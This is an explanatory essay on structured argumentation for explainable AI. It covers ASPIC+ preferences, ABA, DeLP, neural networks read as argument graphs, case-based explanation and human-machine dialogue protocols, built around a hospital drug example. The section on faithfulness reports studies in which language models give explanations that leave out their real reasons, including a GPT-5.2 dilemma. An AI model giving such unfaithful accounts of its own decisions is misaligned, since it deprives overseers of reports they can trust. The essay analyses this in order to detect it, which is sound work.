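In the drug example, C2 and B3 attack each other, so the recommendation depends on how *own* compares with *mismatch*. Suppose the hospital trusts a direct comparison of patient numbers more than the filing. Then C2 defeats B1, B2 and B3, the counterattack by B3 fails, and the grounded extension is {A1, A2, A3, C1, C2}, so the program recommends X. If the hospital ranks neither premise above the other, C2 and B3 defeat each other and the grounded extension shrinks to {A1, A2}. The program still accepts that the patient has Y, but it reaches no conclusion about the drug. The bare graph couldn't have separated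 the diagnosis from the prescription, because it had a single node for both.

Designers usually rank individual premises and rules, and the program derives a ranking of whole arguments from them. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) names the last-link and weakest-link principles as two of the most popular ways to do this. Last-link compares only the last defeasible rules in each argument, or the premises if neither argument uses a defeasible rule. Weakest-link compares all the uncertain parts of each argument, meaning its ordinary premises and defeasible rules. When both arguments contain both kinds, one is weaker if it ranks lower on both.

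Prakken shows the difference with a professor who snores in a university library:

- r1: snores ⇒ misbehaves
- r2: misbehaves ⇒ deny access
- r3: professor ⇒ don't deny access

Suppose r1 ranks lowest, r3 in the middle and r2 highest, and the premise that the person snores is less certain than the premise that they are a professor. Under last-link, the program compares r2 with r3, so the argument for denying access wins. Under weakest-link, the program also considers r1 and the less certain premise about snoring, which make that argument the weaker one, so the professor stays.

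This weakest-link result uses the "elitist" way of comparing sets, in which a set of rules is weaker if one of its members ranks below every member of the other set. Under the "democratic" alternative, every member of the weaker set must rank below some member of the other. Since r2 doesn't rank below r3, neither argument is weaker, so they defeat each other and the grounded semantics accepts neither. The same facts, rules and ranking can therefore give three different answers.

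Last-link seems right for the library, because the conflict is between two rules about access. Prakken then gives an example with the same structure but different content. Someone born in Scotland is normally Scottish, and Scottish people normally like whisky, but fitness lovers normally don't. Doubt about whether the person is Scottish should also weaken the conclusion that they like whisky, so weakest-link seems better. Some researchers therefore recommend last-link for legal and other norms and weakest-link for beliefs about the world.

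A prescription involves both a belief about the world, in the step from symptoms to Y, and a treatment guideline, in the step from Y to X. Last-link would let a highly ranked guideline make up for a very uncertain diagnosis, so weakest-link looks safer to me here, though it is harder to apply, at least for language models. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Qwen3.5 27B solved 50.1% of tasks under last-link and 28.5% under weakest-link.

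Last-link can also produce an unwanted result. Patients sometimes get a new number, so a careful designer might make s1 defeasible and drop s2. But last-link ranks any argument that uses a defeasible rule below one that uses none, and B1 is a premise, so it uses none. C2 can then never defeat B1, however reliable the comparison of numbers is, and the program withholds X. The designer can avoid this by entering *own* as a defeasible rule without conditions (⇒ own), because the program then compares two rules.

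### How a careless system contradicts itself

Caminada and Amgoud (2007) proposed "rationality postulates", conditions that the accepted arguments in any extension should meet:

- Closure under subarguments: if an argument is in the extension, so are all its subarguments.
- Closure under strict rules: anything that follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules is also an accepted conclusion.
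- Direct consistency: the accepted conclusions never include both p and ¬p.
- Indirect consistency: they still don't after one adds everything that follows by strict rules.

These conditions need stating even though every extension is conflict-free, because "conflict-free" only means free of defeats, and a contradiction doesn't always produce a defeat. In an example that Prakken adapts from Caminada and Amgoud, a man wears a ring, so he is presumably married. He is also a party animal, so he is presumably a bachelor. The designer adds the strict rule married → ¬bachelor and ranks the rule about party animals above the rule about rings.

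The argument for "not a bachelor" rebuts the argument for "bachelor", but the attack fails because the argument for "not a bachelor" is weaker under last-link. The argument for "bachelor" can't attack back, because "not a bachelor" is the conclusion of a strict step. The program also has no argument for "not married". Since no argument defeats another, the program accepts under every semantics that the man is married, a bachelor and not a bachelor. If the example were about two drugs that must never be combined, instead of marriage and bachelorhood, the program would recommend both.

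Adding the reversed rule, bachelor → ¬married, fixes this. The program can then extend the stronger argument to "not married", which defeats "married" and removes the contradiction. The drug example includes both s1 and s2 for the same reason. Modgil and Prakken proved that ASPIC+ satisfies all four postulates if the strict rules include all such reversals, the axioms are consistent and the preference ordering is "reasonable", a technical condition that both last-link and weakest-link orderings meet.

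Allowing attacks on strict conclusions, which seems simpler, works for some semantics but not all. If all the rules rank equally and both reversals are present, allowing these attacks produces a preferred extension that contains "married" and "bachelor" but not what strictly follows from either. The grounded semantics doesn't have this problem, and Caminada and colleagues argue that such attacks make discussions more natural. In their example, John says that Bob will attend two conferences, and Mary replies that Bob's budget covers only one trip. Under standard ASPIC+, Mary has to argue that Bob will miss one conference because he is attending the other, although she doesn't know which he will choose.

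Another problem arises if the strict rules include all of classical logic, where a contradiction entails everything. If two arguments about one patient reach opposite conclusions, the program can combine them into an argument against any claim, including a recommendation for a different patient. Depending on the preferences, this argument can keep that recommendation out of the grounded extension. Grooters and Prakken prevent this by applying strict rules only to consistent sets of statements and by forbidding chains of strict steps.

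Prakken has also questioned whether closure under strict rules is always desirable. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one prize, it is reasonable to accept that any given ticket will lose. But if we accept this for every ticket, it strictly follows that all of them will lose, which is false. Small doubts add up when an argument combines many uncertain conclusions. Similarly, a hospital might accept each of ten thousand records as correct without accepting that all of them are. Prakken proposes requiring closure only for inferences from at most one fallible argument.

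### Three other ways to build an argument

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) places all uncertainty in assumptions. *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation* defines an argument as a deduction of a claim from a set of assumptions. Each assumption has a "contrary", and one argument attacks another if its claim is the contrary of an assumption the other uses. The drug rule becomes "give X if the patient has Y and nothing rules X out", where "nothing rules X out" is an assumption. Argument b derives the contrary of that assumption by assuming that the entry is this patient's, and c attacks b's assumption.

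This makes ABA easy to explain, since every objection has the form "you assumed this, and here is a reason to think otherwise". But the designer has to provide an assumption wherever an exception might arise. *ABA+* (2016) adds preferences to ABA. The defeasible rules in some versions of ASPIC+ can be translated into ABA, but Prakken thinks rebutting and undercutting are worth keeping separate because people argue in those ways.

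Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) can often resolve conflicts between arguments without a ranking of the rules. García and Simari's *Defeasible Logic Programming* defines an argument as a minimal set of defeasible rules that, together with the facts and strict rules, yields the conclusion without contradiction. When two arguments conflict, the program can prefer the more specific one, which uses more information or reaches its conclusion more directly. In their example, birds usually fly, chickens usually don't, and scared chickens usually do. Tina is a scared chicken, and the program concludes that she flies because the rule about scared chickens is the most specific.

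If a designer writes "patients with Y get X" and "patients with Y and the contraindication don't get X", the second rule overrides the first because it is more specific. The explanation is just as short: the usual rule has an exception, and this patient falls under it. But if the designer shortens the second rule to "patients with the contraindication don't get X", neither rule is more specific, and the conflict is unresolved. Specificity also can't settle the Nixon diamond, for which DeLP returns "undecided". García and Simari allow designers to use explicit priorities instead.

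In deductive argumentation, an argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where the premises Φ logically entail the claim α. With classical logic, Φ must also be consistent and contain no unnecessary premises. The pair identifies the premises that support the claim, but *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* notes that it doesn't include a specific proof, so a reader may still not see how the claim follows.

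Classical logic also allows "if P, then Q" to be reversed into "if not Q, then not P", which is awkward for rules with exceptions. Prakken's example is "men usually have no beard", which reverses to "people with a beard usually are not men". In the hospital, the rule "if the patient has Y and everything is normal, give X" would allow an argument that a patient who shouldn't get X doesn't have Y. The designer then needs extra preferences to stop such arguments from succeeding, whereas a program that uses defeasible rules never builds them.

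| Formalism | What an argument is | What an objection targets | What is easy to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPIC+ | premises and the rules applied to them, step by step | an ordinary premise, a defeasible step or its conclusion | where the reasoning went wrong, and what survives |
| ABA | a deduction from assumptions | an assumption | what the program takes for granted |
| DeLP | a minimal, non-contradictory set of defeasible rules | the final or an intermediate conclusion | which exception overrode which general rule |
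| Deductive argumentation | premises that entail a claim | a premise or the claim | which evidence the claim depends on |

I think ASPIC+ gives a person the most detail to check for errors, but the designer also has the most chances to make mistakes.

### Ready-made questions

A doctor who sees every step of an argument may still not know which step to doubt. The philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of defeasible argument, called argument schemes, and gave each a list of critical questions for testing it. In the argument from expert opinion, a claim is presumably true if an expert asserts it and it falls within that expert's field.

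Prakken treats schemes as defeasible rules and critical questions as pointers to counterarguments. He works this out for a scheme about people in a position to know something, which is related to the scheme for expert opinion. Applying the same method to Walton's six critical questions about expert opinion gives the following.

| Critical question | Attack it can lead to |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | undermines the premise that E is an expert |
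| Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | undermines the premise about E's field |
| What did E assert that implies A? | undermines the premise that E asserted A |
| Is E personally trustworthy? | undercuts the step from E's assertion to A |
| Do other experts agree with A? | rebuts A, if another expert asserts the opposite |
| What evidence supports E's assertion? | undercuts the step, if there is none |

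Suppose the hospital system withholds X because a specialist recorded the contraindication. A doctor working through the list would ask at the third question what the specialist wrote and about whom, which could reveal the mix-up. The system can use the same list to question the doctor. If the doctor says that a colleague approved the drug, the system can ask whether the colleague works in the relevant field and had seen the entry.

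One sentence can require several schemes. When a witness named Bob reports seeing John in Holland Park, Prakken's program first infers that Bob remembers seeing John there, then that Bob did see John there, and finally that John was there. Each step can fail for different reasons. Bob had since read newspaper reports with John's picture, and these could have distorted his memory, so the program rejects the second step without concluding that Bob lied.

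In this formalisation, asking a question can't change the outcome by itself. The undercutter for an unreliable source needs a premise that the source is not credible, so a doctor with only a suspicion can't defeat the argument. A designer could instead suspend the argument until somebody answers the question, but then anyone could block any recommendation by asking questions. The better choice presumably depends on whether a wrong recommendation or a delay does more harm.

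### Who writes the rules and ranks them?

Even the small drug example needed three premises, five rules, a ranking and a decision about which rules are strict. Once somebody has supplied all this, programs such as TOAST and PyArg can compute the result. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Relating the ANGELIC Methodology to ASPIC+*, connect ASPIC+ to an existing method for collecting expert knowledge, with law as the main application. In LLM-ASPIC+, a language model translates the text and an ASPIC+ program resolves the conflicts. Someone still has to check the rules, because no user can attack a rule that the model wrongly marks as strict.

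Preferences are harder to check than rules. A doctor can read "Y ⇒ give X" and judge whether it is sound, but it is often not obvious whether that rule should rank above another. A set of 100 defeasible rules has 4,950 pairs, although only those that come into conflict matter. Prakken lists several possible grounds for a ranking, including the reliability of sensors or witnesses, statistical strength, how recent a rule is and legal precedence. These can produce different rankings, and ASPIC+ accepts whatever ordering the designer enters. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) deals with the case where the preferences are only partly known.

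The ranking can decide a case before the doctor says anything. Suppose the company that built the hospital system ranks file entries above staff observations. The doctor then reports that the patient numbers differ. C2's attack on the premise *own* now fails, while B3's attack on *mismatch* succeeds, so the program withholds X. It also concludes that the numbers match, although the doctor sees two different numbers.

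One solution is to make preferences the conclusions of arguments too. Prakken gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a newspaper may report on a cabinet minister's illness. One appeals to privacy and the other to the public significance of the information. The first then argues that privacy takes priority in this case because the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work. The other person could attack that argument with medical evidence. In the hospital example, the program would have to give its reason for trusting the file over the staff, and the doctor could answer that the entry has another patient's number.

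## Can an argument graph explain a decision that another model made?

In ASPIC+ and its relatives, the program that evaluates the arguments also makes the decision. But a hospital may prefer a neural network that has learned from thousands of old records, and such a network contains no arguments. Researchers can still draw an argument graph for it. What a doctor can learn from that graph depends on how it relates to the model that decides:

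- The graph may compute the decision itself. Čyras and colleagues cite a program that predicts the outcomes of legislation by building an argument graph from past cases. If someone deletes an argument, the program makes its prediction without it.
- The graph may be an exact translation of another model. One such translation covers PageRank, the algorithm that ranks web pages by the links between them. Pages and links become arguments, and their strengths are the PageRank scores. A fault in the graph is then a fault in the model, but someone has to go and repair the model.
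- The graph may only approximate the other model. A fault in the graph could then come from the approximation, and the model could have faults that the graph leaves out.

### A neural network read as arguments

A feed-forward neural network passes numbers from its inputs through one or more "hidden" layers of neurons to an output. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into a fixed range, here between 0 and 1. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that this is also a gradual semantics for a QBAF whose attacks and supports carry weights. Each neuron becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. With φ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a neuron with bias θ has:

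- base score τ = φ(θ)
- final strength σ = φ(θ + sum of w·σ′ over all attackers and supporters), where w is the weight of the connection and σ′ is the strength of the argument it comes from

Suppose a tiny network advises whether to give drug X. Its inputs are the symptoms, the contraindication entry and the mismatch between patient numbers, each 1 if present and 0 if not. It has one hidden neuron, with a bias of −2, and an output neuron, "give X", with a bias of −1.

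| Argument | Base score | Supporter | Attacker | Strength without the mismatch | Strength with the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden neuron | 0.12 | entry (+4) | mismatch (−4) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| give X | 0.27 | symptoms (+4) | hidden neuron (−6) | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The network contains the earlier arguments a, b and c, where b is the hidden neuron and c is the mismatch. The translation is exact because the arguments' strengths are the numbers that the network computes.

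The example is readable only because it has one hidden neuron, whose weights were chosen to give it a meaning. In a trained network, a hidden neuron usually receives something from every input and nobody has decided what it stands for, so the argument it represents has reasons attached but no stated claim. The number of connections is also a problem. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and one output has 13,100 attacks and supports if every neuron connects to the whole next layer.

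Potyka concedes that networks remain hard to understand after translation because they are large and dense. The semantics satisfies nearly all of 14 properties proposed for gradual semantics, and does better on them than DF-QuAD, even though neural networks weren't designed for argumentation. But satisfying these properties doesn't help a doctor understand what an individual neuron represents. The translation may be more useful in the other direction. A designer can draw a small graph of meaningful arguments, convert it to a network, and learn its weights and base scores from data, so that the graph itself computes the decision.

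### Merging neurons to get a smaller graph

In *SpArX*, Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2023) shrink the network before they translate it. They run data through it, group the neurons in each hidden layer that give similar outputs, and merge each group into one neuron. As Kim and Lee (2025) present the procedure in *ILLC*, the merged neuron gets the average of its members' biases and incoming weights, and the sum of their outgoing weights.

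Suppose two neurons output 0.80 and 0.84 and feed the same neuron with weights of −3 and −2. Together they contribute −4.08. The merged neuron outputs about 0.82 with a weight of −5, so it contributes a similar amount, −4.10. But if the two neurons output 0.1 and 0.9 for an unusual patient, the merged neuron represents neither well.

Ayoobi and colleagues use two measures of how far the smaller, merged network departs from the original. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the two networks' outputs. Structural unfaithfulness does the same for the hidden neurons, comparing each with the merged neuron that replaced it. To explain one decision rather than the whole network, they give more weight to data points that resemble that case.

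The structural measure matters because two networks can agree on every patient for different reasons. If all the patients on one ward happen to have the contraindication, a network that withholds X because of the ward gives them the same advice as one that withholds it because of the contraindication, but only the second should reassure a doctor.

Ayoobi and colleagues compared their method with LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's outputs around one case, and with HAP, a method for pruning networks. *A Little of That Human Touch* reports that their method was more faithful than both. Ayoobi and colleagues did not test whether people understood the graphs.

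In a deep network, the errors from merging neurons accumulate from layer to layer. Kim and Lee reduce this by compressing one layer at a time and recomputing the outputs before they group the neurons in the next. In a test on data about 569 breast tissue samples, using a network with 20 hidden layers of 100 neurons, input-output unfaithfulness fell from 0.0131 to 0.0104. This is a reduction of about 21%, although they call it a 26% improvement. Structural unfaithfulness, the mismatch inside the network, fell by only 6%, from 0.4342 to 0.4084.

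Even when the total error is small, the reasons a user cares about most could have changed. Peacock, Mansi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*, looked for such changes on four data sets, about irises, diabetes, cancer and criminal reoffending. They scored how much each argument and each relation contributed to the output, before and after compression. With 10% to 60% compression, about 70% of the ten highest-scoring arguments stayed in the top ten. For relations, meaning attacks and supports, the share was generally only about 30%, with a range from 23% to 62%.

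This is a problem for argument graphs in particular, since their relations distinguish them from a list of important features. The evidence is limited, though. The contribution scores ignore the weights of the relations, and the scores for relations take so long to compute that the researchers used networks with at most ten neurons per hidden layer.

Peacock and colleagues also tested whether a correction to the small graph works on the original network. They calculated how the weights in the small graph would have to change to produce a desired output, then spread those changes evenly over the original connections. This produced the desired output in only 2% to 21% of cases, although it usually moved the output in the right direction. They suspect that spreading the changes evenly was a mistake. For now, a doctor who finds a bad attack in the small graph can use it to decide what to investigate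 in the network, but can't rely on this method to correct the network.

### Citing past cases

Outsiders often can't see a network's weights because a company owns them. In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma use only the training data, the model's observed outputs, and knowledge of which outcome each feature favours. They justify an output by citing similar training cases, much as lawyers cite precedents.

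Their running example is about the misuse of trade secrets. Suppose a classifier finds misuse in the new case below.

| Feature | Favours | Precedent 1: misuse | Precedent 2: no misuse | New case: misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| defendant deceived the owner | misuse | yes | no | no |
| defendant bribed an employee | misuse | no | yes | yes |
| owner took security measures | misuse | yes | no | yes |
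| information is available elsewhere | no misuse | yes | yes | no |
| product can be reverse-engineered | no misuse | no | no | yes |
| owner told outsiders | no misuse | yes | yes | yes |

The proponent of the classifier's output cites precedent 1. An opponent can attack this citation by naming differences that make the new case weaker, such as the absence of deception and the fact that the product can be reverse-engineered. Differences that make the new case stronger can't be used in this attack. For example, the information was available elsewhere in precedent 1 but not in the new case, which strengthens the finding of misuse.

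The opponent can also cite precedent 2, which had the opposite outcome. The proponent replies that this time the owner took security measures and the information is not available elsewhere. The proponent might answer the point about missing deception by saying that bribery is just as dishonest. The model allows such replies, but someone has to supply the reasons behind them, which is why Prakken and Ratsma call it "top-level". The exchange follows the rules of the grounded game.

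An outcome is "forced" if a precedent has that outcome and no relevant differences from the current case. For example, a case might involve deception and security measures, with nothing in the defendant's favour except that the owner told outsiders. That case must count as misuse, because it is at least as strong as precedent 1. Users can find errors by comparing the forced outcome with the classifier's. If the two differ, then the classifier has departed from its training data, someone was wrong about which outcome a feature favours, or the precedent was a bad decision.

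But the method can make a bad classifier look good. Prakken and Ratsma stress that it shows how a decision can be justified, not how the classifier reached it. If a hospital's network recommends X because of the patient's ward, the method could still cite earlier patients with the same symptoms who received X.

Prakken and Ratsma tested the model on three data sets and concluded that it may be feasible in practice. The main difficulties were that there were many possible explanations to choose from, and that these contained too many features and too little meaningful information about them. They call for experiments with human users. They also doubt that the model suits non-linear classifiers, because it assumes that each feature always favours the same outcome. It can't represent a feature that favours an outcome only if another feature is present.

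### Compared with a list of feature scores

Feature attribution is simpler. SHAP, a widely used method, gives each input its Shapley value, so a doctor sees one number per feature. SHAP works badly when features interact. Suppose drugs A and B each treat a condition but are dangerous together. A network outputs 1 if the patient takes exactly one of them and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally common in the data, so the average output is 0.5.

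SHAP gives each feature −0.25 both for a patient who takes both drugs and for a patient who takes neither, yet the first should stop taking a drug and the second should start. A graph could contain "takes at least one drug" as a supporter and "takes both drugs" as an attacker. The attacker is strong for the first patient, and the supporter has no strength for the second. A doctor who sees the feature values next to the SHAP scores may work this out without the graph, but that becomes difficult with 30 features.

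However, the graph is harder to read than SHAP's output. For the network with 30 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, SHAP would give 30 numbers. Even if compression leaves only ten neurons in each hidden layer, the graph still has 410 attacks and supports, and somebody has to work out what each merged neuron means. Peacock and colleagues mention word clouds of the most important inputs as one aid.

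There is little direct evidence on which kind of explanation is better. *A Little of That Human Touch* reports that one argumentative method had advantages over SHAP "in certain conditions". That method represents only inputs and outputs, so the result doesn't show that including hidden neurons justifies a larger graph. In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) included the inner layers and report that people found the explanations comprehensible, but the study compared these explanations with those from other argumentative methods.

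### Faithful by construction?

A graph that computes the decision seems to avoid all these problems. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* calls such graphs "faithful by construction". In the paper's system, a language model reads clinical guidelines on glioblastoma (a brain tumour), writes arguments for and against each treatment, and estimates each argument's base score. A program then calculates the final strengths with DF-QuAD.

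The claim is correct for the calculation, but the graph doesn't show why the language model wrote these arguments, or why it gave one of them 0.9 rather than 0.6. A model that had learned to favour X on a certain ward might write a medically sound argument for X and give the contraindication a low score, without mentioning the ward. The program would use these arguments exactly as shown, but the doctor wouldn't see that the ward had made the difference.

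In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models explain their own decisions. They showed other models a decision, with and without the first model's explanation, and asked them to predict what that model would decide in a similar case. Across 18 models, all older than today's best, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The study tested explanations in ordinary prose, but a model that writes arguments for a graph could also leave out its real reasons.

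*MARS* (Choi, 2026), a system for detecting malicious software, shows the strength and the weakness of this design. A language model makes claims about a program, such as that it tries to evade analysis, and rates their severity. A fixed formula adds up the scores. The claims don't attack each other, so this isn't argumentation, but it divides the work in the same way. Choi could reproduce every stored verdict exactly and apply a revised formula to old claims, even after the provider had withdrawn two of the models. But all six models in the main comparison were more accurate, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points, when they gave a verdict directly. In a smaller test, their direct verdicts were also more consistent from run to run. So the claims and the formula together lost something that the models could use when they answered directly.

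Defenders of argument graphs can reply that a doctor can check an argument without knowing where it came from. If the graph makes the decision, users can at least see errors in its arguments and correct them by changing scores or adding arguments. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that people should treat a language model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how it reached its answer. As a small example, the glioblastoma system's language model listed the drug lomustine as a separate treatment when it belonged under a broader type of chemotherapy. The researchers could see the mistake in the list of treatments, and it did no harm to the rest of the process.

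This reply works well for false statements, which a knowledgeable reader can recognise. It is weaker for base scores, because few doctors could say whether an argument's score should be 0.6 or 0.7, and in a close case the difference could change the advice. It is weakest for omissions. If the language model never writes argument c, nothing in the graph shows that c is missing, and only someone who already suspects a mix-up will add it.

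A hospital can look for hidden influences by running the same record twice, changing only the ward. If the scores differ and no argument mentions the ward, something outside the graph is affecting the advice. One pair of runs isn't enough because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, language models can answer the same question differently each time, and even a missing comma can change the answer. The hospital would have to run each version many times and check whether the scores differ more between wards than between runs for the same ward.

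## How do a person and a machine argue under agreed rules?

A hospital can run such tests before it adopts a system, but a doctor with a patient waiting can only ask the machine for its reasons and object to the bad ones. This helps only if the machine has to answer and can't withdraw a claim when challenged and then repeat it soon after. Philosophers worked out rules for such exchanges between people, and researchers have since turned some of these rules into protocols that a program can follow.

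### Rules for settling a disagreement

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, of the University of Amsterdam, described an ideal they called a critical discussion, in which two parties try to settle a difference of opinion on the merits. It has four stages. In the confrontation stage, the parties establish that they disagree. In the opening stage, they agree on the rules and identify the facts they both accept. In the argumentation stage, one party defends a standpoint against the other's doubts and objections. In the concluding stage, they decide whether the defence succeeded.

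Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give ten rules and treat every violation as a fallacy. These five matter most for a machine:

- Neither party may prevent the other from putting forward a standpoint or doubting one.
- Whoever puts forward a standpoint must defend it when asked.
- An attack must address the standpoint that the other party actually put forward.
- Nobody may deny an agreed starting point, or pass something off as agreed when it isn't.
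- If the defence fails, the defender withdraws the standpoint. If it succeeds, the other party withdraws the doubt.

A system that prints a recommendation without reasons breaks the second rule whenever someone asks why.

Enforcing such rules requires keeping track of who said what. The philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the commitment store for this purpose around 1970. It is a public record of what each party has asserted or conceded, and retracting a statement removes it from the record. A party can be committed to a statement without believing it. If a doctor concedes a point just to get back to work, the other party can still hold the doctor to it.

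The right rules also depend on what the parties want from the conversation. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe (1995) distinguished several types of dialogue, including these five.

| Type | Situation at the start | Purpose | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | one party doesn't accept the other's claim | settle who is right | the machine defends withholding drug X |
| Inquiry | nobody can yet prove the answer | prove or disprove a hypothesis together | whose contraindication is in the file? |
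| Information-seeking | one party knows something the other doesn't | pass it on | the doctor asks what the entry says |
| Deliberation | something has to be done | choose an action | which treatment should the patient get? |
| Negotiation | interests conflict | reach a deal | two wards divide a small stock of X |

### What a protocol specifies

A protocol specifies the moves, when each is allowed and how it changes the commitment stores. It also determines whose turn it is, when the dialogue ends and what the outcome is. A small protocol for persuasion could have five moves.

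| Move | Allowed when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| claim p | the dialogue opens | adds p to the speaker's store |
| ask why p | p is in the other party's store | the other party must give a reason or retract p |
| argue p because q | someone asked for a reason for p, or p contradicts the other party | adds p and q to the speaker's store |
| concede p | p is in the other party's store | adds p to the speaker's store |
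| retract p | p is in the speaker's store | removes p |

The parties take turns. Each can make several moves in a turn but can't repeat an argument. Neither may end a turn with contradictory commitments, or with a challenged claim that no longer has a reason to support it. The dialogue ends when the party that made the opening claim retracts it or the other party concedes it. The drug example could go as follows under these rules.

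| Turn | What happens | Machine's store afterwards | Doctor's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine claims that the doctor should withhold X. | withhold X | empty |
| 2 | The doctor asks why. | withhold X | empty |
| 3 | The machine argues that the contraindication entry is this patient's. | withhold X; the entry is this patient's | empty |
| 4 | The doctor argues that it isn't, because the patient numbers differ. | withhold X; the entry is this patient's | the entry is not this patient's; the numbers differ |
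| 5 | The machine concedes both statements and retracts both of its own. | the entry is not this patient's; the numbers differ | the entry is not this patient's; the numbers differ |

In turn 5 the machine could instead have argued that patients sometimes get new numbers, and the doctor would have had to answer. It could not have ignored the objection or repeated itself.

The doctor has won, but the dialogue was only about whether to withhold X, so neither party is committed to giving it. To settle whether to give X, they need a second dialogue in which someone puts forward the symptoms and the diagnosis.

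*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) describes protocols in which a program builds an argumentation framework from everything the parties said and computes which claims stand. The outcome then depends on the arguments rather than on who gives in. Under the small protocol above, by contrast, a tired doctor who concedes too early would lose.

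### A dialogue for understanding the machine

A doctor may want to know why the machine gave its advice before deciding whether to challenge it. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023) designed a protocol for this in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*. It aims to help the person understand the machine's reasons for a decision, even if they still disagree with it.

The machine has a knowledge base, which is a set of logical statements. The person has one too, but it represents what the person thinks the machine knows, and it can be empty. Neither can see the other's knowledge base. The arguments are deductive, and the rules allow four types of move.

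| Move | Who can make it | Allowed when |
|---|---|---|
| query | the person | the statement is a premise the machine has used, the person hasn't asked about it yet, and it doesn't follow from what the person thinks the machine knows |
| support | the machine | the person has just queried the statement, and the machine has an unused argument for it |
| refute | both | the speaker has an unused argument that contradicts something the other party argued |
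| understand | both | the speaker has no other move |

The person opens with a query about the decision, and then the person and the machine take turns, making one move at a time. Every move goes into the speaker's commitment store, and each party can use statements from the other's store to build a counterargument. The dialogue ends when the person plays "understand".

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue terminates. The knowledge bases are finite, the parties can't repeat themselves, and the "understand" move is available whenever no other move is. They also prove that every terminated dialogue succeeds, meaning that everything the person asked about follows from the person's updated knowledge base. The proof is short because the update adds the premises of the machine's arguments and deletes any of the person's original statements that conflict with them.

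The success theorem therefore holds whether or not the machine is right. In the worked example, the machine doesn't answer the person's last objection to its reasoning, but both parties play "understand" and the dialogue counts as a success. This makes sense for a knowledge base that describes the machine's reasoning. A doctor who learns that the machine attributes the entry to this patient now understands the machine correctly, even though the machine is wrong about the entry. The protocol has no move for conceding or retracting, and nothing updates the machine's knowledge base, so the doctor can find the error through the dialogue but has to correct it elsewhere.

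In 62 of the 64 simulated comparisons that Vasileiou and colleagues report, the person's knowledge base ended up more similar to the machine's after a dialogue than after a single explanation. However, the longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, which is too many for a doctor to work through.

They also ran an experiment with 100 participants recruited online, of whom 97 finished, all with at least an undergraduate education. Participants had to find out why a household robot called Roomie was offline. One group received a single explanation, which a program had computed from what the researchers assumed people knew after reading the introduction. The other group could choose from four prepared questions and then ask more or stop. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong, and rated the interaction.

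| Group | Participants | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, several questions asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The gap in comprehension between the two main groups is very large, but the score of 0.30 is suspiciously low. Each question had four possible answers, so blind guessing would score about 1. The introduction probably pushed people towards wrong answers. It mentioned a flashing light suggesting that the internet port was in use, which was one of the wrong answers. The correct answer was that the battery was low.

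People in the dialogue group could uncover further causes by asking, while the others received only what the program assumed they needed. The experiment therefore shows that people learn more when they can get more information, but not that the back-and-forth itself helped, because no group received all the same facts in one text. The people who asked several questions also chose to do so, and may have been more interested to begin with. Roomie's account was correct, so nobody had to find an error in it.

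### Guessing what the other party believes

A machine could choose better explanations if it had an estimate of what the doctor already believed. Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, developed a way to estimate this during the dialogue. The machine starts by treating every possible combination of beliefs as equally likely. If the doctor then says it's "quite likely" that the entry belongs to another patient, the machine treats this as a probability of 0.7. It scales up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the entry is another patient's until they total 0.7, and scales the rest down to total 0.3. After giving its own arguments, the machine asks how much the doctor trusts them and converts the answer into a probability, using a curve from psychology that corrects for how people misjudge probabilities.

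Of 150 participants, 143 completed the study properly. They discussed with an automated assistant whether a fictional venue suited a company event, choosing their replies from prepared counterarguments. After each round, they ranked four views of the venue by how likely each seemed, and the researchers compared this ranking with the one the method predicted. The rank correlation was at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for three simpler methods. Two random rankings of four items, without ties, would agree this well about 17% of the time. The method therefore predicted people's rankings better than chance, but the simpler methods achieved most of that improvement.

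Average trust in the assistant's arguments also rose, from 0.51 to 0.63 among the 44 people who did two rounds and from 0.51 to 0.66 among the 99 who did three. Tang and colleagues count this as a success, but in a hospital more trust is an improvement only if the assistant is right. The study also had no comparison group, and the arguments differed in strength, so trust may have risen just because the later arguments were better.

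### When the two sides weigh arguments differently

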